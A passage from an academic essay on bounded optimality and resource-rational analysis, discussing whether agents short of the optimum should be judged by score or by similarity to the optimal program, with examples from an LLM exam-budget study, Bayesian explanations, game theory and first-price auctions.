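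In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth, and could skip questions or take them in any order. Because tokens used on one question were unavailable for the others, the study did not have to assign a penalty to each token used.

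The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when a model worked on it. Later questions got fewer tokens, especially in longer exams. A question's point value had almost no relation to the tokens spent on it, with correlations of 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model also got wrong when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. The models' choice of questions overlapped with the set worth the most points per token no more than a random choice would.

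Telling the models to plan their budget usually made them attempt more questions, but not the more valuable ones. If the weights are part of the machine, the instructions Fan and colleagues tried did not fix the problem, though another prompt might.

Software around the model could sometimes allocate the budget better than the model did. In exams where the easiest questions carried the most points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower (out of 100) when the hardest questions came first than when the easiest came first. A program that sorted the questions by their stated points before the model saw them would have recovered most of that loss. In the 20-question exams, giving every question an equal share of the budget and solving each separately also beat the models' own allocation, by 5 points on average, but in the five-question exams it did worse by 2.6 points. Part of the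 advantage of solving questions separately may be that the other questions don't distract the model.

If the machine includes such software, the models' shortfall on those exams is at least as large as these gains. It could be larger, because nobody has found the best way for any of these models to take an exam.

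## Whether similarity returns when agents fall short of the bounded optimum

Almost no agent more complicated than a mail sorter has a known bounded optimum. Russell and Subramanian thought strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to reach with a larger choice of programs, and Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people to reach it. Rich and colleagues give reasons to doubt that evolution could always find a resource-rational mind. A pass-or-fail standard would therefore be of little use. A useful standard also has to compare agents that fall short, which is what closeness to the ideal was supposed to do.

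We can compare agents that fall short of the bounded optimum by how far their scores fall below the optimal program's, or by how much they resemble that program in what they do or how they work. Only the second comparison requires a similarity relation, and to make it, someone again has to choose which respects matter.

### Near in score and near in form

An answer can be almost as good as the best one without being anything like it. Suppose Anna finds her garden path wet and wonders whether it rained and whether the sprinkler was on.

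| Explanation | Probability | Differences from the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rain, sprinkler off | 0.45 | 0 |
| no rain, sprinkler on | 0.44 | 2 |
| rain, sprinkler on | 0.10 | 1 |
| no rain, sprinkler off | 0.01 | 1 |

The second most probable explanation can be almost as probable as the best one yet differ from it in every respect. Kwisthout (2018), in *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks*, separates closeness in probability from closeness in content and calls the two orthogonal. Kwisthout argues that in a model of human thought, an explanation that doesn't resemble the best one is not a valid approximation of it, even if the two are about equally probable. Kwisthout also proves that finding an explanation that is both among the most probable and similar to the best is at least as hard as finding the best.

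The same gap exists in other optimisation problems. According to van Rooij, Hamilton and colleagues in *Approximating Solution Structure*, a method can get close to the best value without getting close to the structure of the best solution, and vice versa. They measure structural closeness with a distance function, such as the number of differences in the table, and somebody has to choose that function.

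Game theorists have the same problem with equilibria. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, but *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes that there may be no exact equilibrium nearby. Suppose two players play 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. If each cooperates until the other betrays, both end with 3,000 points, and neither could gain more than 2 by switching strategy. Yet in every exact equilibrium between players without computational limits, both betray in all 1,000 rounds.

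*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) calls a point "near" if it is close to an exact answer, and "almost" an answer if it nearly satisfies the condition that defines one. For many common problems, a point that is near enough also almost satisfies the condition, though the reverse need not hold. With computer programs, even a program very close to the best one may perform much worse, since a chess program with one wrong instruction may crash on the first move.

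### A bound on the shortfall

Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 7 limits the shortfall of a program that has to learn its decision rules from experience. The program can lose value in two ways. A learned rule may be worse than the best rule with the same running time, and a mistaken estimate of a rule's quality may lead the designer's method to put the rules together badly. If l is the program that the method builds, then

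V(lₒₚₜ, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

Here ε is the allowed shortfall of a learned rule from the best rule with the same running time, and ε_q is the allowed error in an estimate of a learned rule's quality. The bound holds with a probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the optimal program, δ is the chance that a learned rule falls short by more than ε, and δ_q is the chance that an estimate is off by more than ε_q.

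The proof compares l with a program s, which runs the learned rules that have the same running times as the rules in lₒₚₜ.

1. A program's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules, where the weights depend on when the deadline is likely to fall. If each learned rule is at most ε worse than its counterpart, s is at most ε worse than lₒₚₜ.
2. For the same reason, the estimated value of any program built from the learned rules is within ε_q of its true value.
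3. The method chose l because l had the highest estimated value. At worst it overestimated l by ε_q and underestimated s by ε_q, so l is at most 2ε_q worse than s.

Adding the two losses gives ε + 2ε_q. (Strictly, the last step needs good estimates of every rule that might end up in l, so the probability should allow for all of them and not just for m.)

Suppose ε is 0.01, ε_q is 0.02, δ and δ_q are both 0.01, and the optimal program has two rules. Then the shortfall is at most 0.05 with probability above 0.96. In the example with three decision rules and a bounded optimum of 0.25, a shortfall within this bound means a score of at least 0.20. Running r₃ alone scores 0.21, which is within the bound, even though it shares no rule with the optimal program that runs r₂ alone.

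The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee resemblance. A small error can change which program the method builds. If the method estimates r₁'s quality as 0.21 instead of 0.20, it will run r₁ before r₂, and if it estimates 0.19, it will leave r₁ out. Both programs have a true value of 0.25. The learned rules can also make different decisions from the best ones. If two neural networks each read 83% of zip codes correctly but never misread the same letter, they disagree about 34% of the mail. Both sort the same number of letters correctly, so the post office has no reason to prefer one over the other.

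### What a percentage of the optimum means

Scores are enough to rank agents on a single task, but people also want to know how far an agent falls short, and they often express this as a percentage, such as Lieder's figure of 88% for people choosing between bets. In the three-rule example, running r₃ alone scores 0.21 out of a possible 0.25, or 84%. But a utility function has no natural zero. Adding 1 to the utility of every outcome changes no preference, yet it raises the percentage to 1.21/1.25, or about 97%.

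A high percentage may also mean very little. *z-Approximations* points out that if even the worst solution to a problem is within a certain factor of the best, an algorithm that guarantees only that factor may return the worst solution.

Measuring from the worst program's score instead of from zero makes the percentage independent of the choice of scale. Among programs that run at least one of the three rules, the worst is r₁ alone, which scores 0.16. r₃ alone then achieves (0.21 − 0.16)/(0.25 − 0.16), or 56%. But if the machine is also allowed to do nothing, the worst score is 0 and the figure returns to 84%.

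One could also count how many programs an agent equals or beats. There are 15 ways to run one or more of the rules without repeating any. Seven are worth 0.25, seven are worth 0.21 and one is worth 0.16, so r₃ alone equals or beats 8 of the 15 (53%). This figure depends on whether we treat programs as separate when they differ only in a useless last step.

Some comparisons stay the same under any change of zero or unit. For example, r₃ alone falls short by 0.04 and r₁ alone by 0.09, so the first shortfall is always less than half the second. Unlike the percentage, the shortfall doesn't need a zero, and it has a plain meaning where a designer or experimenter has stipulated the utilities, as Icard allows. It might be the number of exam points lost or letters missorted.

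### A perfect state or a way of scoring

Philosophers have considered two ways of using a standard that already allows for human limits. Robert Pasnau proposed in 2013 that we first describe perfection "for beings such as us, in a world such as ours", and then ask how much of it we can reasonably expect in everyday life. Thorstad calls such a perfect state a p-ideal. He prefers to start with what he calls a normative standard, which evaluates beliefs and ways of thinking directly, such as the requirement to use the most reliable method of inference available.

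The definition of bounded optimality contains both a perfect program, lₒₚₜ, and a way of scoring any program, V. If agents should approximate lₒₚₜ, we need to know what counts as approximating it. The number of rules a program shares with lₒₚₜ is a poor guide to how well it scores. The optimal program runs all three rules. Running r₁ and then r₃ shares two of those rules but scores only 0.21, while running r₂ alone shares one and scores 0.25. The theory of the second best would lead us to expect this kind of result.

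If we judge agents by their score, V, we don't need to ask how similar they are to the bounded optimum. An engineer who wants to measure an agent's shortfall needs to know the optimal program's score, but not how the program works. Scores are therefore most of what a judge needs, although someone still has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable.

### Bids or payoffs

In a debate about auctions, economists disagreed about whether to measure people's distance from a theory by their payoffs or by their behaviour. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Suppose there are four bidders, and the item is worth anything from €0 to €100 to each, with all values equally likely. If they care only about their average profit, the theory predicts that each will bid three quarters of what the item is worth to them. In experiments, people bid more than this.

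Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected to measuring the discrepancy in bids rather than in expected payoffs, which he thought more natural. He concluded that, on that measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple theory. The two measures can give very different impressions. Someone to whom the item is worth €50 should bid €37.50, for an expected profit of €1.56. Bidding €42, which is €4.50 too high, lowers the expected profit by only 16 cents, to €1.40.

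In a reply with the same title, Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) argued that payoffs matter only as far as people care about them, and that utility has no fixed unit for judging a loss small. They added that Harrison had looked at median bids, which seldom win, so almost any error in them appears to cost little. In one series of their experiments, people earned $22.48 on average but could have earned $48.42 by bidding as the theory predicted. Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect on bids, and people still bid too much in later experiments with payoffs up to 20 times as large. Carelessness about small sums therefore seems a poor explanation of their bids.

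Cox and colleagues thought that risk aversion might explain the high bids. In the €50 example, €42 is the best bid for a bidder whose utility is profit raised to the power of 0.57, so a bidder with that utility function has no shortfall.

The dispute shows why someone judging a bidder's performance can be satisfied with a small shortfall while someone forecasting the bid is badly wrong, although the dispute was not about limits on thinking. When many bids earn nearly the same amount, a forecaster who knows only that someone is close to the maximum has little idea what they will bid.

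### Three programs worth 0.25

The same thing happens with the decision rules, even when agents reach the optimum exactly. The seven best programs include r₂ alone, r₁ followed by r₂, and all three rules in order. On Russell and Subramanian's machine, a program acts when it has run all its rules or when the deadline arrives, whichever comes first, and acting early doesn't affect the score.

| Deadline | r₂ alone | r₁, then r₂ | r₁, then r₂, then r₃ |
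|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | has no answer | gives r₁'s answer | gives r₁'s answer |
| 6 seconds | has given r₂'s answer after 5 seconds | gives r₁'s answer | gives r₁'s answer |
| 9 seconds | has given r₂'s answer after 5 seconds | has given r₂'s answer after 7 seconds | gives r₂'s answer after 9 seconds |

When the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which happens half the time, the agent that runs r₂ alone either relies on a different rule from the other two agents or has no answer when they have one. Knowing that an agent is boundedly optimal therefore doesn't tell a forecaster whether it will have an answer after three seconds.

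Lieder and Griffiths write that applying bounded optimality to people gives a theory that "uniquely identifies how people should think and decide". Their definition does not guarantee this, because several minds or heuristics can share the highest value. Their diagram of possible minds has an axis for different mechanisms that perform equally well.

Even without a tie, the optimal program predicts the behaviour only of an agent that is exactly optimal. A defender could object that exact ties are rare, and that this one would disappear if running the machine used anything of value. Suppose each second of running lowers the score by 0.001. The average running time is 3.75 seconds for r₂ alone, 4.55 for r₁ followed by r₂, and 5 for all three, so r₂ alone becomes the only optimal program. But an agent that runs r₁ and then r₂ falls short by 0.0008, about 0.3% of the optimum, and still differs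 from the optimal program half the time.

### Similar in which respects?

Lieder and Griffiths write that as researchers make the assumed limits more realistic and the predictions more accurate, the model "should become increasingly more similar" to the mechanisms behind people's responses. That similarity would be more useful to a forecaster than a high score. The claim requires a similarity relation, and recent work offers several.

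*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) measures the distance between a model and a person's behaviour by counting how many of the person's choices would have to change for the model to fit all of them. Under the model, those choices are mistakes, and each counts equally, however much money the person gave up. Because the score compares behaviour, two quite different mechanisms can get the same score.

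*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) compares mechanisms. A language model rates the similarity of two theories from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they would produce the same choices for the same reason. It is instructed to ignore differences in wording and parameter values. This makes sense for checking whether an automated scientist has rediscovered a known rule, but resource-rational analysis depends on parameter values. In the two-button task, the number of samples is a parameter, and the analysis aims to find its best value. An agent that takes one sample and an agent that takes five follow the same rule, but they make different choices, and perhaps only one of them is optimal.

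*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from one or more theories of how the mind works and derives a list of structural features, such as a working-memory buffer. A model gets 1 for each feature it has and 0 for each it lacks. A separate score records where the model reproduces a feature's function without its mechanism. The choice of theory therefore determines which respects of similarity count.

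These measures can disagree about the three programs in the table. With a deadline of 9 seconds, all three give r₂'s answer, so their choices are the same, but they differ in the rules they run and the time they take.

Similarity therefore returns, but in its least harmful role. As Giere proposed, the purpose of a comparison determines which respects matter, so a psychologist who wants to predict response times has a good reason to care about similarity in timing.

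### How much a better model leaves for similarity to do

Defenders of resource-rational analysis can best reply that better models make the choice of a similarity relation matter less. If a model includes the operations a person can really perform, with their true speeds and resource use, the procedure derived from it should correctly predict the person's choices, errors and response times together. Similarity measures that give conflicting results for a rough model then begin to converge, because a model that matches the person in every respect meets the standard on all of them. Lewis and colleagues' study of reading made some progress in this direction by using one model for both eye movements and answers.

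Revising the model works well as long as the discrepancy comes from a limit the modeller left out. Suppose an agent answers after three seconds, although the model predicts that it will run only r₂. The modeller might discover that r₁ is more reliable than it seemed, with a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2. Running r₁ first is then the better program, and the corrected model predicts the early answer without appeal to similarity.

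But the agent may instead run r₁ first out of habit, even though its machine could just as easily skip it. A forecaster should add the habit to the model to improve the predictions. The agent then becomes optimal by description, as Anna did with her habit of glancing at the data. Someone judging the agent should leave the habit out of the model and record a shortfall of 0.0008.
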